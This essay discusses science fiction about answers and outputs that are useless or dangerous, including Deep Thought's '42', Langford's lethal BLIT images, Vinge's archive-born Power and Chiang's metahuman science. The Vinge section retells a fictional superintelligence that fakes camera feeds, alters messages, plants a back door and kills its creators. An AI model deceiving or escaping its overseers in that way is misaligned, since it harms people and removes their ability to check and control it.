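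The narrator tells the reader that Answerer knows everything, but the two men have only legends to go on. Answerer refuses most of their questions, and so would a broken machine that called every question meaningless. Suppose the men start with a 50% chance that Answerer is genuine, and a genuine machine would refuse 80% of their questions. After ten refusals in a row, that chance falls to about 10%. It would fall much less if all ten questions rested on the same mistake, because the refusals would then count as little more than one piece of evidence.

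The questioners could have tested Answerer by asking for something they could check, such as the factors of a very long number. Morran might also have asked about measurements instead of theories. He asks whether the universe is expanding, and Answerer says that "expansion" doesn't apply. If he had asked what his instruments would read when pointed at a certain galaxy, he would have needed fewer assumptions and could have checked the answer himself.

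### Knowing most of the answer

Sheckley's story ends with a rule that the vanished race had once understood but forgotten: "In order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer." The discovery of Neptune is a good example. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier asked where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course. To ask this, he already had to know the law of gravity, the path of Uranus and roughly what sort of object would explain the difference. He calculated the only missing part, the planet's position, and in 1846 an observatory in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it on the first night of looking.

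Mercury was straying too, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it didn't exist. Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that the law of gravity needed correcting. If Le Verrier had asked Answerer where the planet was, it would presumably have called the question meaningless. Even "there isn't one" would have saved astronomers a lot of searching, though it would have left Mercury's path unexplained.

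Lingman notices that Answerer's refusals contain information of this kind. He concludes that all the men's basic assumptions are wrong, and adds, "At least we've determined that much." If only one of a thousand assumptions were false, they could find it in about ten questions by asking each time which half of the list contained it. If every assumption is false, as Lingman believes, they have no such shortcut, and he doesn't have long to live.

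In the exchanges Sheckley reports, nobody asks Answerer what to ask. Morran wonders how they are supposed to know the right question, but he says this only to Lingman. Answerer knows the right questions, because it mutters them to itself in its spare time. It might have rejected Morran's question too, but it was the best one either man thought of.

### Seven and a half million years

Adams wrote *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as a BBC radio series and turned it into a novel in 1979. The episode about the computer Deep Thought aired on 29 March 1978, according to British Comedy Guide. The episode is similar enough to Sheckley's story to raise the question of influence. Adams later said he had not read Sheckley until after the first book was published. But in 1979, before the novel came out, he named Sheckley among the funny science fiction writers he liked in an interview with Shircore,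 in *Douglas Adams*. Adams may have discovered Sheckley between writing the radio scripts and giving the interview, or he may have misremembered.

The Aegis Institute's *Deep Thought and the Origins of Earth* (2023) reprints the novel's version of the scene for a school exercise. A race of hyperintelligent beings is tired of arguing about the meaning of life, mainly because the arguments interrupt their favourite sport, so they build a computer the size of a small city. Two programmers, Lunkwill and Fook, ask it for "the Answer". Deep Thought asks, "The answer to what?" They reply, "Life! The Universe! Everything!" They still have not stated a question, but Deep Thought accepts their list of topics, confirms that there is an answer and says that it will have to think about it.

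Two philosophers then force their way in and demand that the programmers switch it off. Majikthise says that the search for ultimate truth belongs by law to working thinkers, who will lose their jobs if a machine finds it. He asks what the use is of sitting up half the night arguing about whether God exists if the machine "gives us his bleeding phone number the next morning". His colleague Vroomfondel demands "rigidly defined areas of doubt and uncertainty", and they threaten a national philosophers' strike.

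Deep Thought buys the philosophers off. It says the program will take seven and a half million years, and in the meantime everyone will want to hear theories about the answer. It tells them that as long as they keep disagreeing violently in the popular press, they can live well for the rest of their lives. They are delighted and leave. Like Elzer on HARLIE's board, they objected to the machine because of money, so money satisfies them. They were also the only people in the room whose profession involves asking what a question means, and now they have a financial interest in arguing about the answer instead.

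The descendants of the programmers' people wait 75,000 generations for the answer. When the day comes, Loonquawl and Phouchg sit down in front of the computer, which warns them twice that they won't like the answer and then tells them it is "Forty-two".

Nobody can check 42, Deep Thought's answer to life, the universe and everything. Repeating the calculation on an equally fast machine would take another seven and a half million years. Even with a faster machine, nobody has said what conditions the answer has to meet, so 41 would have fitted just as well. By contrast, a pupil asked to factor 8,051 can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. If a second Deep Thought also produced 42, people would have good evidence that the first had made no mistake, but they still wouldn't know what the answer meant.

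Deep Thought tells Loonquawl and Phouchg that it checked the answer "very thoroughly", and that the real problem is that they have never known what the question is. When they ask for the question, it says it can't work it out. This should have made them ask what it had checked the answer against. Someone can be sure of an answer without knowing the whole question. If a person thinks of a secret number, doubles it, adds 84, halves the result and subtracts the secret number, the answer is 42 whatever the number was. But someone who knows this trick can describe its steps, and Loonquawl and Phouchg never ask Deep Thought to describe its own.

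Even if 42 is correct, Loonquawl does not know what it means. A forecast of sunshine may be false, but people understand it, so they can plan a picnic around it and find out from the rain if it was wrong. More checking makes a forecast more useful, but even complete certainty that 42 was correct would give Loonquawl nothing he could use. If nobody would act differently because of an answer, the gain g and the loss l in the break-even rule are both zero, and the threshold l / (g + l) is undefined (0/0). The guests at Lem's Golem lectures were better off because they got a simplified version they could follow.

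A meaningless answer is also less dangerous than a false one, because people can't act on it. The only danger in this scene comes from the crowd outside, which Phouchg expects to lynch them.

### The computer called Earth

Deep Thought offers to design a greater computer that can find the question. The new computer will be called the Earth, include living things, and run for ten million years. On the day it was switched on, Deep Thought had already called itself the second greatest computer in the universe, after one it would eventually design, and had refused to say more, so it may have known from the start that its own work wouldn't be enough.

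Its owners go down to Earth disguised as mice and run the program by pretending to be the subjects of laboratory experiments. Five minutes before the ten-million-year program ends, aliens called Vogons demolish the planet to make way for a hyperspace bypass. The mice have saved no earlier results, so they lose everything, but they still have the blueprints and order a second Earth. In the sequel, *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), psychiatrists turn out to have hired the Vogons because they feared for their careers if anyone found the question. The philosophers had earlier made the same objection and been paid, but nobody thought of paying the psychiatrists.

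The mice have a quicker option than waiting another ten million years. They have been offered chat show appearances in their own dimension and, according to LitCharts' *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to the Galaxy*, need a question that "sounds good". Arthur Dent left Earth just before it was destroyed, so the real question may still be in his brain, which they offer to buy. When he escapes, they make up a question: "How many roads must a man walk down?" In the passage that Shmoop quotes, one mouse praises it for sounding significant "without actually tying you down to meaning anything at all".

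It is easy to invent a question whose answer is forty-two. Six times seven and 41 plus one both give it, as do infinitely many other sums, so knowing the answer hardly narrows the search for the question. A match would be good evidence that a question was the right one only if someone had found it without looking at the answer.

Arthur later does something close to this. He pulls letters at random from a bag, hoping that his brain will guide his hand, and spells out, "What do you get if you multiply six by nine?" Someone finally has both a question and an answer, and can quickly check whether they match. Six times nine is 54, not 42, so either the question or the answer is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Adams blames the question. Settlers from another planet had landed on prehistoric Earth and spoiled the program, so an extra five minutes might not have helped.

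### "42 will do"

Six times nine does make 42 in base 13, where "42" means four thirteens plus two. Readers noticed this and looked for other hidden meanings. *Douglas Adams' 42*, a 2026 web essay, reproduces an internet post of 3 November 1993 in which Adams rejected them all. He wrote that the number was a joke. He had needed "an ordinary, smallish number", looked out into the garden and thought, "42 will do".

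Adams's account of thinking of the number at his desk may leave something out. The essay draws on a 2023 book from his archive, edited by Kevin Jon Davies, which traces the number back to 1973. Adams was then working on a training film with John Cleese, and there was talk of finding the plainest, most boring number for a line about a work surface. The following year, a colleague changed 79 to 42 in a sketch. By 1977 they had used 42 in an address, 42 Logical Positivism Avenue, named after a school of philosophers who held that a claim about the world is meaningless if nobody could test it. The essay uses this history to cast doubt on Adams's account. He could have thought of the number at his desk and still have been remembering an old joke. In both versions, he wanted a number with no special meaning.

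Adams published an answer, 42, with no message in it, and people still found several meanings there. He had accidentally run the test that Lem's scientists should have tried with a false signal. A scientist on I'm a Scientist, a website where researchers answer pupils' questions, mentions that cricket has 42 laws, but adds that anyone could probably draw up a similar list of examples for another number.

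### Do people need the right question first?

Sheckley's closing line makes a stronger claim than Deep Thought, which says only that people will know what the answer means once they know the question. But both stories suggest that a perfect machine is useless to anyone who can't ask a precise question, which is only partly true.

The question "What are the factors of this number?" is precise, and a schoolchild can ask it about a number that would take a computer years to factor. The child knows what a right answer would look like without knowing any of the factors. Medicine has many useful answers to vague questions. In the seventeenth century, European doctors learned that the bark of the South American cinchona tree cured some fevers. Many of them thought bad air caused these fevers, and nobody discovered the malaria parasite until 1880. The doctors asked what would cure a fever without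 knowing that "fever" covered dozens of different diseases, and the answer still saved lives.

The vagueness was a problem, because the bark did nothing for patients whose fevers had other causes. But in the early eighteenth century the Italian doctor Francesco Torti used this failure to sort fevers by whether the bark worked, so the answer to a poor question helped him ask a better question. The scientist on I'm a Scientist describes the same process on a smaller scale. Researchers often get cryptic answers from an experiment, so they plan a better one.

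Such answers are useful because people can act on them and see what happens, as when a patient takes the bark and either gets better or doesn't. Nobody can test Adams's 42 this way. Sheckley's rule therefore works best for questions like "What is life?", where the person asking can't say what would count as an answer or what they would do with one.

It also depends on a machine that won't help. A patient who asks a doctor "What's wrong with me?" has framed the question badly, so the doctor asks where it hurts. Answerer wishes it could do something similar, and Sheckley blames its builders. Deep Thought's owners have less excuse. Loonquawl and Phouchg are the first people to hear it speak in seven and a half million years. If someone had asked after the first thousand years what form the answer would take, and it had been able to say "a number", their descendants could have avoided more than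 99.9% of the wait.

Adams told Coston (2013), in *original complete douglas adams*, that he was using science fiction to parody everything else. The joke here is mostly about people who want one plain answer to all their problems. Just before Deep Thought speaks, a man on a platform promises the crowd that they will never again wake up wondering who they are, what their purpose is, or whether it really matters if they don't get up and go to work, although nobody has asked the computer that last question.

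## Langford and Vinge: outputs that are dangerous to read or run

Deep Thought's answer was useless but harmless to read. In David Langford's stories about "BLIT" images, a computer produces pictures that kill the people who look at them, so people can't safely take the usual precaution of inspecting an output before deciding what to do with it.

Suppose, as in the break-even rule, that 99% of a machine's outputs are good, and that each good one brings a gain of 1 and each bad one a loss of 99. Someone who can inspect them safely will use the good ones and discard the rest, for an average gain of 0.99 per output. If just looking at a bad one causes the whole loss, the average falls to 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0, so inspecting the outputs is no safer than using them all blindly.

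### A picture that crashes the brain

Langford told Liptak in *Author Spotlight* that he got the idea from *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book about mathematics and minds. Hofstadter describes a recording that nobody can play because its vibrations destroy the record player. Langford wondered whether a picture could do the same to a human brain, and the British magazine *Interzone* published the resulting story, "BLIT", in 1988.

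Langford set out the invented science in *Comp.basilisk FAQ* (Langford, 1999), a spoof list of questions and answers for an internet discussion group, published in the journal *Nature*. In the 2006 revision on his website, Ansible, a researcher called Vernon Berryman imagines the mind as a computer program. The mathematician Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules covering basic arithmetic leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Berryman reasons that the mind must likewise have thoughts it cannot think, and that trying to think one would crash it. His Berryman Logical Imaging Technique, or BLIT, turns such a thought into a picture, which enters through the eyes before the viewer can refuse it. People call the first of these pictures the Parrot, after the shape it has when blurred enough to look at safely.

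The encyclopedia article *BLIT (short story)* summarises "What Happened at Cambridge IV" (1990), a story written as the suicide note of the deputy director of Berryman's laboratory, which tells how Berryman found the lethal image. The deputy director is in love with Berryman and stages a fake act of sabotage to win him more government money. The sabotage accidentally kills a colleague, Ceri Turner, while she is recording her own brain activity. Berryman uses her recordings to work on an image that reproduces the signal of a dying brain. The laboratory can't afford glasses that would scramble his view of the screen, and the image kills him in his chair. Despite the laboratory's secrecy, the deputy director then posts disks of the image to people on a security watchlist, hoping to start a terrorist movement.

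In "BLIT", a terrorist named Robbo sprays the Parrot through a stencil onto walls in a mostly Asian neighbourhood and the door of a gay pub, wearing goggles that break up his view like a kaleidoscope. When the police catch him, four of them look at the stencil and die. Their colleagues complain that they can't prosecute him for the deaths, because the stencil is the only evidence and nobody can confirm what it is without dying.

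They give up too easily. A healthy adult has roughly one chance in 500 million of dying in any given minute, so the deaths of four officers as they looked at the same stencil are overwhelming evidence that it killed them. A pathologist could explain this to a jury without anyone unwrapping the stencil, and Robbo's goggles suggest that he knew what it would do.

Robbo expects to get away with a fine for graffiti. Alone in his cell, he starts remembering the fragments he saw through the goggles, his brain puts them together, and he dies. The goggles limited how much of the pattern he saw at once, but not how much he saw in total. If each glimpse had shown a random tenth of the pattern, 22 glimpses would have shown him about 90% of it. A laboratory that let researchers see a dangerous output one small piece at a time would have the same problem, unless it made sure that no one person saw enough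 pieces to put the output together.

### A world without pictures

Governments respond by restricting pictures in general. According to the FAQ, websites and e-mails may contain only plain text, and anyone who wants to display an image online needs a licence that governments rarely grant. Many countries execute people for posting an image file to a discussion group. The ban has to cover even holiday photographs because no official can safely look at a picture to check that it is harmless. Software could compare each picture with the BLITs already on file, but it might miss a new one.

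Whether the ban is justified depends on how common the images are. Suppose a person sees 1,000 pictures a day. If one picture in a billion were a BLIT, that person would have about one chance in 2,700 of dying from one each year, many times the risk of dying on a British road. If it were one in a trillion, the risk would be about one in 2.7 million, and most people would probably want the ban lifted. Because hardly anyone looks at pictures under the ban, it is harder to find out which figure is closer.

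The authorities have also classified Berryman's original paper, but this has limited effect because other researchers were already following up his ideas. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory soon produced a second BLIT, and MIT "disastrously" produced a third. Researchers are also more likely to die as the staff at Cambridge IV did if they don't know how those deaths happened.

The text-only rule is also incomplete, because it blocks pictures but allows instructions for drawing them. In "BLIT", a popular magazine encourages its readers to generate a star-shaped fractal (a pattern that shows new detail however far one zooms in), and parts of it turn out to be deadly. The FAQ reports two families of BLITs in the Mandelbrot set, the most famous fractal. The formula for that set, which starts from zero and repeatedly squares the number and adds a constant, fits on one line of plain text.

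The FAQ withholds the location of the images in the set, and this secrecy is worthwhile because the images would be hard to find by searching. At a magnification of a million, the whole set would cover about a trillion screens, and someone who looked at one every second would need more than 30,000 years to see them all.

### The second kind of darkness

By the time of *Different Kinds of Darkness* (2000, reprinted in Lightspeed), an activist has broken into a BBC studio and shown the Parrot on live television, killing millions. Some parents have let doctors put chips in their children's optic nerves. The chips black out the street and anywhere else a BLIT might be. Nobody has told the children about the chips. They know only that it is always dark outside the windows, and that their teachers can see in the dark but they can't.

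A boy called Khalid finds a strange picture in the school photocopier and founds the Shudder Club, whose members take turns staring at it. The picture is the Trembler, a weaker BLIT that some countries use for riot control. The school shows it to pupils who are leaving for two seconds under medical supervision, but Khalid works up to twenty seconds. Then a new boy, Harry, who is borderline epileptic, looks at it and has a fit.

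The head teacher, Ms Fortmayne, tells the club that they are "specially privileged children", that their parents had a choice, and that they will get full control of the chips when they leave school. This is a fair defence of the chips, since losing the view of a street matters little if seeing it might kill them. Khalid points out that the school also uses the darkness to keep pupils out of certain corridors, and she doesn't answer. A school that can hide parts of its building from pupils can easily use that power to enforce ordinary rules.

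Her defence of the chips doesn't justify hiding them from the children. The chips would work just as well if every child knew about them, and knowing that BLITs exist doesn't kill anyone. If the adults had explained what a BLIT looked like, Khalid might have handed the picture in, and Harry might not have had his fit. Children who knew about the chips might have tried to switch them off, but the school could have guarded the controls without keeping the chips secret.

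The chips also help make the school a target. Jonathan, a member of the club, works out in Fortmayne's office that the terrorists, who call themselves Deep Greens, object to biochips. That afternoon, the caretaker opens the school's side door, and a copy of the Parrot that someone has pinned to the outside swings in with it. The caretaker glances at it and dies. Jonathan also sees it, but he survives and crumples it up before the other pupils can look. The chips don't hide a BLIT that moves into a lit corridor, because they black out places instead of pictures. The censor circuits in "A Logic Named Joe" failed in a similar way, because they blocked subjects instead of dangerous conclusions.

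Mr Whitcutt, the maths teacher, thinks the club's game worked as a kind of vaccination. The evidence from the Parrot is thin, because only one trained child, Jonathan, survived a brief look and only one untrained adult didn't. Jonathan may have survived because of his age, or because he crumpled the paper quickly. The Trembler provides better evidence. Jonathan improved from eight seconds to more than ten, and Khalid can outlast whole crowds of adults. But one of the six children who tried it had a fit, and nobody could test the vaccine against the Parrot without risking a child's life. Whitcutt admits that the authorities wouldn't have dared to try it.

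Langford sides with the children. The school rewards Jonathan by reprogramming his chips, and he sees his first real sunset. He had seen sunsets on video, but now he thinks the screen "lied by what it didn't tell you". This happy ending depends on his survival. If he had died, the adults could have used the club to argue for stricter secrecy, though they would still have had to explain the black corridors and the picture they had left in the photocopier.

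### The library at the edge of the galaxy

The researchers in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) know from the start that the archive they have found may be dangerous. It had been lost for perhaps five billion years on a planet just inside the Transcend, a region where machines can become something like gods. In Vinge's galaxy, minds and machines can be more powerful the further they are from the centre. The critic John Clute explains in his introduction to the novel that humans evolved in the Slow Zone, where conscious computers are very unlikely and nothing travels faster than light. Conscious computers and faster-than-light travel are possible further out, in the Beyond, and the Transcend lies past that.

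In the prologue, Vinge (1992) describes a small group from a human civilisation called Straumli Realm that settles above the archive with their families. They joke about the curse of the mummy's tomb but resolve to be careful anyway. They plan to spend one to five years writing their software by hand, finding out where and when the archive came from, and learning "a secret or two" that will make Straumli Realm rich. They bring their own trusted computers and put off linking the site to the rest of the galaxy. They reason that the archive is only a library, with no life or working machinery.

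That would have been good protection if they had read the archive without acting on it, but they follow its recipes to build a local network faster than anything at home, then use more recipes to extend it. The prologue doesn't mention them testing any recipe before they follow it. Their trusted computers end up as little more than screens and keyboards for the new machines, so anyone checking the network has to rely on its own output.

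They even take safety advice from the archive. It suggested keeping supply ships away as a precaution, and none has come for six months. That leaves nobody from outside to notice that something is wrong, and only two ships to escape in.

After about a year, the network becomes a superhuman mind, or Power, and the humans barely notice. Two programs that began as copies of two of the archaeologists, Sjana and Arne, hide inside it. When the Power is three days old, the copies already know that it will kill everyone, and that until it is ready it will fake the pictures from every camera and alter every message from home.

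The copies think that the real Sjana and Arne suspect something. The two humans stand in an airless tunnel with their helmets touching so that they can talk without a radio, but the dust at their feet relays what they say. By this stage, the Power has had a chance to change any evidence they could get. They also can't act quickly enough, because in its final burst of growth the Power changes more in ten seconds than a human civilisation does in ten thousand years.

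Some of the humans try to leave anyway. They spend days loading their children, in cold sleep, onto a freighter and refitting an armed frigate, and they list the work as preparations for departure. The Power knows and lets them continue because they are still useful. After both ships have taken off, it finds an old inventory record showing that someone put a container of data on the frigate a hundred hours earlier. It abandons its timetable, has no more use for the people left behind, and aims a communications laser at the frigate.

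The frigate's crew has shut down most of its sensors. "They thought by not looking that they could be safe," Vinge writes. But the frigate can't jump to another star without the sensor that reports engine faults. The laser shines on that sensor, and the signal opens a back door that the Power had planted in the ship's software. The Power takes over too late to stop the jump, and the frigate explodes. The freighter gets away, and the Power hardly notices.

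The freighter turns out to be carrying a countermeasure. According to EBSCO, the same process released the Power and produced this countermeasure, which eventually saves the galaxy, though much of its high civilisation suffers a long setback.

The researchers could have taken part of the archive to the Slow Zone and tried its recipes there, where a network would have been very unlikely to wake up. The container on the frigate shows that they could move data. They would have got rich more slowly, but they had no urgent need for the money. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge recalls an early draft in which Straum was an empire that released the evil in a desperate attempt to avoid losing a war. Under the break-even rule, that empire had more reason to gamble, because it also faced a heavy loss if it left the archive alone. The rest of the galaxy would have shared the danger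 but gained nothing from the empire's victory.

### Viewers and builders

The Parrot harms each viewer individually. A broadcast can reach millions of viewers at once, but the people it kills can't show it to others, so each new attack needs a living person. A recipe, by contrast, leads its readers to build things that may then build more. If one machine copies itself every day, and every copy does the same, there will be more than a billion machines after thirty days.

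The Parrot's harm is also easy to recognize, and when the caretaker fell, Jonathan knew at once that the paper was dangerous. The archive's recipes, by contrast, first produced an excellent network that the researchers expected to make Straum famous, so each success encouraged them to try another recipe. A rule to stop at the first sign of harm would limit the deaths from a poster, but at the archive it would have applied only after the Power had taken control.

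People can at least read a recipe without following it, as a cook can safely do with one for poisonous mushrooms. This helps less when nobody can tell what a recipe does without trying it, as Hippke and Learned argue about complex messages from space. It may not help at all when a machine does the reading. The frigate's sensor only had to receive light for the Power to get in. The crew needed that sensor to escape, so they couldn't shut it off the way a person can shut their eyes to the Parrot.

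### When to leave an output unread

In *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, Langford quotes a good objection to this caution from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The heroine complains that people waste resources on the "Langford visual hack" whenever they act on the tiny chance that, because someone could think of it, somebody could do it. If imagining a danger were enough reason to avoid it, nobody could open an envelope. People can just as easily imagine that the envelope contains a warning about an approaching asteroid, so they need some evidence before they treat leaving it sealed as safer.

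Langford's characters have plenty of evidence of the danger, because people who look at the Parrot die. Vinge's researchers have only stories of other races that "had played with fire and had burned for it". Such stories probably understate the danger. Suppose 100 expeditions open archives and ten destroy themselves, but only two of those ten leave a record. A historian who knew of the 90 survivors and the two recorded disasters would estimate the risk at about 2%, when it was really 10%. Even a 2% risk would be a good reason not to build an unknown machine, but not much of a reason to avoid reading the archive's history.

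Finding out which part of an output is dangerous can kill people. SF Encyclopedia's *Basilisks* describes Christopher Cherniak's "The Riddle of the Universe and Its Solution" (1978), in which a riddle hidden in a mass of data puts people into comas. Nobody can isolate the riddle because identifying it is always fatal. In principle, volunteers could find it by repeated halving, as they could find a single false assumption on Lingman's list. With 1,024 files, this would take ten rounds of reading and kill about five volunteers. The other 1,023 files would then be safe to read, but nobody could know beforehand whether they were worth five lives.

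Langford and Vinge invented these dangers, and Langford himself says that his ideas came together "in a blaze of implausibility". Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that anything will crash, since rules that can't settle a statement leave it unsettled. In an online discussion of "BLIT" started by thatwhichfalls (2005), another commenter, tss, describes a simple computer that reads a symbol, writes the same symbol back and repeats this forever. No input can stop it, so even if the brain is a computer, it needn't have a fatal input.

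In December 1997, a flashing scene in a *Pokémon* cartoon sent more than 600 Japanese viewers to hospital, most of them children, and some had seizures. But nearly everyone who watched was fine, and researchers know which kinds of flashing are risky. British broadcasters now use software to check programmes for them, so nobody has to watch a dangerous scene to identify it. Langford's governments can't do this for a new BLIT, because the people who study what makes the images deadly keep dying.

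In Vinge's prologue, the researchers let an untested network take over the instruments they needed to judge it, which would have been a mistake even if the archive had been harmless. The prologue is not evidence that ancient archives are likely to be deadly, though. Vinge could just as easily have put a cure for old age in the archive, and then the researchers' precautions might have looked excessive.

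## Ted Chiang: studying results beyond human understanding

The scientists in Ted Chiang's "Catching crumbs from the table" have lived for decades among findings and devices they don't understand, and have come to no obvious harm. Vinge's archaeologists, by contrast, build from recipes they can't judge and lose control of the result within about a year. Chiang published the one-page story in *Nature* on 1 June 2000, and it later appeared as "The Evolution of Human Science". The superior scientists in it are genetically enhanced humans, not machines, but readers have since applied the story to AI.

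### A journal with nothing new to print

The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Its unnamed writer notes that nobody has sent the journal a report of original research for 25 years, because "metahumans" now do all of it. They owe their abilities to the Sugimoto gene therapy, which works only if given before an embryo's brain cells begin to form. The therapy makes the brain compatible with digital neural transfer (DNT), the only way metahumans now share their findings.

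Ordinary people can't use DNT, so their journals print second-hand accounts in human language, which are so poor that they puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Without DNT, human scientists can't fully grasp earlier discoveries or use the new tools, so they fall further behind with each new discovery.

Parents who choose the therapy must decide whether to let their child use DNT. If they allow it, the child grows incomprehensible to them. If they forbid it, the child suffers a deprivation that the narrator compares to that of Kaspar Hauser, a nineteenth-century German youth who said he had grown up alone in a dark cell. Almost no human parents choose the therapy any more.

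Some scientists have left the field, and the rest have taken up what the narrator calls hermeneutics, an old word for the interpretation of texts, especially scripture. The story's title comes from Matthew's Gospel, where a woman asking Jesus for help says that even the dogs eat the crumbs that fall from their masters' table. The allusion likens the scientists to those dogs, which is blunter than anything the narrator says about their position.

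### Texts, appliances and a collider

Scientists began by deciphering what metahumans had published. Metahumans are still publishing, and their work already runs to terabytes, in translations that the narrator calls cryptic but "presumably not entirely inaccurate". A terabyte of plain text would fill about 1.7 million books, so a thousand scholars who each deciphered one book a year would need about 1,700 years to finish one terabyte.

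The narrator reports one success, by a scholar called Humphries, who deciphered some ten-year-old publications on histocompatibility genetics, the study of the genes that affect whether a body accepts transplanted tissue. Recent experiments have confirmed the decipherment. The narrator doesn't describe them, but a good experiment could test whether the deciphered text correctly predicts which of twenty skin grafts will survive. If a worthless reading had an even chance of being right about each graft, it would get all twenty right about once in a million tries.

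Such an experiment shows that the claim about grafts is true. It is weaker evidence that Humphries read the text correctly, because a good geneticist struggling with an obscure passage might come up with a correct idea that the passage doesn't contain. Humphries would then have made an original discovery and credited it to someone else. The narrator believes that human scientists will probably never make another original contribution, but people in this field would have difficulty telling if one of them did.

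Experiments can expose false statements in a translation, but they can't reveal what it leaves out. If the metahumans had published a warning about a side effect and the translator had dropped it, twenty successful grafts would not show that it was missing.

Other scientists take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them, not to make competing products. Their usual method is crystallography, which works out the arrangement of atoms in a material from the way it scatters X-rays or similar beams. It has taught them something about how to assemble materials atom by atom. A device's owner can easily check that it works by switching it on, but learning why it works is much harder. A physicist in 1900 with a complete map of the atoms in a pocket calculator might still have needed decades to learn why it could add. But people can test ideas that come from such a map by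 trying to build something with them.

The third method, which even the narrator calls speculative, is observing metahuman laboratories from a distance. Metahumans have installed the ExaCollider under the Gobi Desert, and human scientists are arguing about the strange pattern of neutrinos it gives off. They measure the neutrinos with a portable detector, another metahuman device whose workings they don't understand, so the odd readings may come from the collider or from unexpected behavior in the detector.

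They could find out more without understanding the detector. A nuclear reactor gives off vast numbers of neutrinos while it is running and far fewer after it shuts down, so they could take the detector to a reactor and see whether the readings rose when the reactor started and fell when it stopped. Galileo did something similar in 1609, when he took Venetian senators up a bell tower to look at ships through his telescope. About two hours later the ships were close enough to see without it, which confirmed what the senators had seen, although nobody had yet published a good theory of the telescope. The reactor test would cover only the kind of neutrinos that reactors produce, and the collider may produce other kinds.

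### "No smarter than we"

Critics in the story call this research a waste of time. They compare it to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could easily get European steel tools. The narrator replies that the comparison would fit if humans competed with metahumans, but there is no evidence that they do in an economy of abundance. The narrator adds that humans are in no danger of extinction or assimilation, that their culture will probably last, and that science is a vital part of it.

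That is a good defence of a pastime. If everyone has enough to eat, a geneticist who enjoys deciphering old papers needs no further excuse. It is a weaker answer to the critics, because people who depended on foreign traders for steel had an excellent reason to learn to work metal themselves, in case the traders stopped coming. If there were a 1% chance each year that the metahumans would stop supplying what humans live on, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be about 39%. If it did happen, human scientists who could make even crude versions of the devices would be extremely valuable. The narrator can't use this argument without admitting that the abundance may depend on the metahumans' goodwill.

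The lack of evidence for a rivalry is not very reassuring either, because metahumans discuss their plans by DNT and humans would be among the last to learn of one.

The narrator's best argument is that humans may notice uses for metahuman science that metahumans overlook, because metahumans' advantages make them unaware of ordinary people's concerns. The narrator's example is a therapy that would let adults gradually upgrade their minds until they equalled a metahuman's. Metahumans might never think to look for one, and the narrator thinks this possibility alone justifies continuing human research.

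The therapy is a strange thing for the metahumans to overlook. The first metahumans all had human parents, who watched their children become incomprehensible, and even an ordinary child would notice that. Perhaps the metahumans have looked for the therapy and failed, or perhaps they don't want humans to join them. The narrator considers only the possibility that they overlooked it, but all three explanations fit the facts equally well.

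The example also undermines the narrator's earlier argument. The narrator expects human culture to survive because no treatment can turn an adult into a metahuman, and then justifies human science by the hope of finding one. If the search succeeded, the best human scientists would presumably be among the first to take the treatment. They might be right to take it, but the human tradition the narrator wants to preserve could then end within a generation.

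The editorial ends with the point that humans invented the technologies that made metahumans possible, "and they were no smarter than we." This is true and should encourage anyone who thinks the human mind is too weak for important work. But those inventors were at the front of their field, so they didn't first have to decipher the results of anyone more advanced.

### Eight million papers a day

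Steven Peck's short story "Démodé" imagines a gloomier response. Its university physicists idle away their careers because AI has made them obsolete by producing eight million papers a day, according to *The Legibility Problem*, a 2026 essay by the computational biologist Matthew Carter.

That is about 93 papers a second. Reading only the titles, at five seconds each, would take about 1,400 people eight hours every day. Chiang's scholars have trouble with the language of what they read, but they can choose a text and study it for ten years, whereas Peck's physicists would have trouble choosing. If ten of one day's papers were very important, someone who read a thousand of that day's papers at random would have about one chance in 800 of finding any of the ten.

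The obvious remedy is to let an AI pick out the best papers, but people can't fully check its choices either. Physicists could partly check them by studying a hundred recommended papers and a hundred random ones, without knowing which were which, and seeing whether the recommended ones were more useful. This would show whether the recommendations were better than chance, but not what the AI had passed over.

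Carter also mentions Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel", whose shelves hold every possible fact mixed with every possible piece of nonsense. Peck's physicists are presumably better off than Borges's librarians, because a random book in that library is almost certainly gibberish, while a physicist would probably learn something from a random paper by a competent AI. Peck's physicists have more to work on than any in history, so their idleness comes from low morale as much as from a lack of understanding.

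### Chess moves and diabetes pills

Chiang doesn't seem to have had computers like Peck's in mind. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, he told Crockett (2025) that language models don't reason and that he saw no good evidence they would become reliable at answering questions. AI's mathematical results of 2026 have made that judgement out of date, and they are the main reason people have returned to his story.

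Carter warns that AI may produce scientific knowledge in concepts that don't match human ones, and in forms that suit other AIs better than people. He calls this the "legibility problem" and starts with the example of chess. In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue by only a point. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers, and for a while a human and a machine together seemed the best player. Then in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in under four hours and beat everyone, and after that, Carter writes, a human partner added nothing. The World Computer Chess Championship met for the last time in October 2024, because its organisers saw no research value in making unbeatable programs stronger.

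Grandmasters now study moves that they can't fully explain, and they play better for it. But trusting a machine is unusually safe in chess. Anyone can test a strange move by playing on from it, and the rules settle who has won within hours. The next game is also the same kind as the last million, so the program's track record applies to it. Carter himself points out that a chess engine can't change how the pieces move, whereas a more powerful scientific intelligence could change the basic concepts of a science. He expects it to, as germ theory and quantum mechanics did, but within months or years instead of generations.

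His medical example is metformin, a diabetes drug that patients have taken for about 70 years. Researchers still don't fully understand how it works, but doctors prescribe it because trials showed that it is effective. Carter stresses that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that AI discoveries may not. But a patient's safety depends mostly on those final trials, and researchers could run the same trials on a pill that an AI had designed for reasons nobody could follow.

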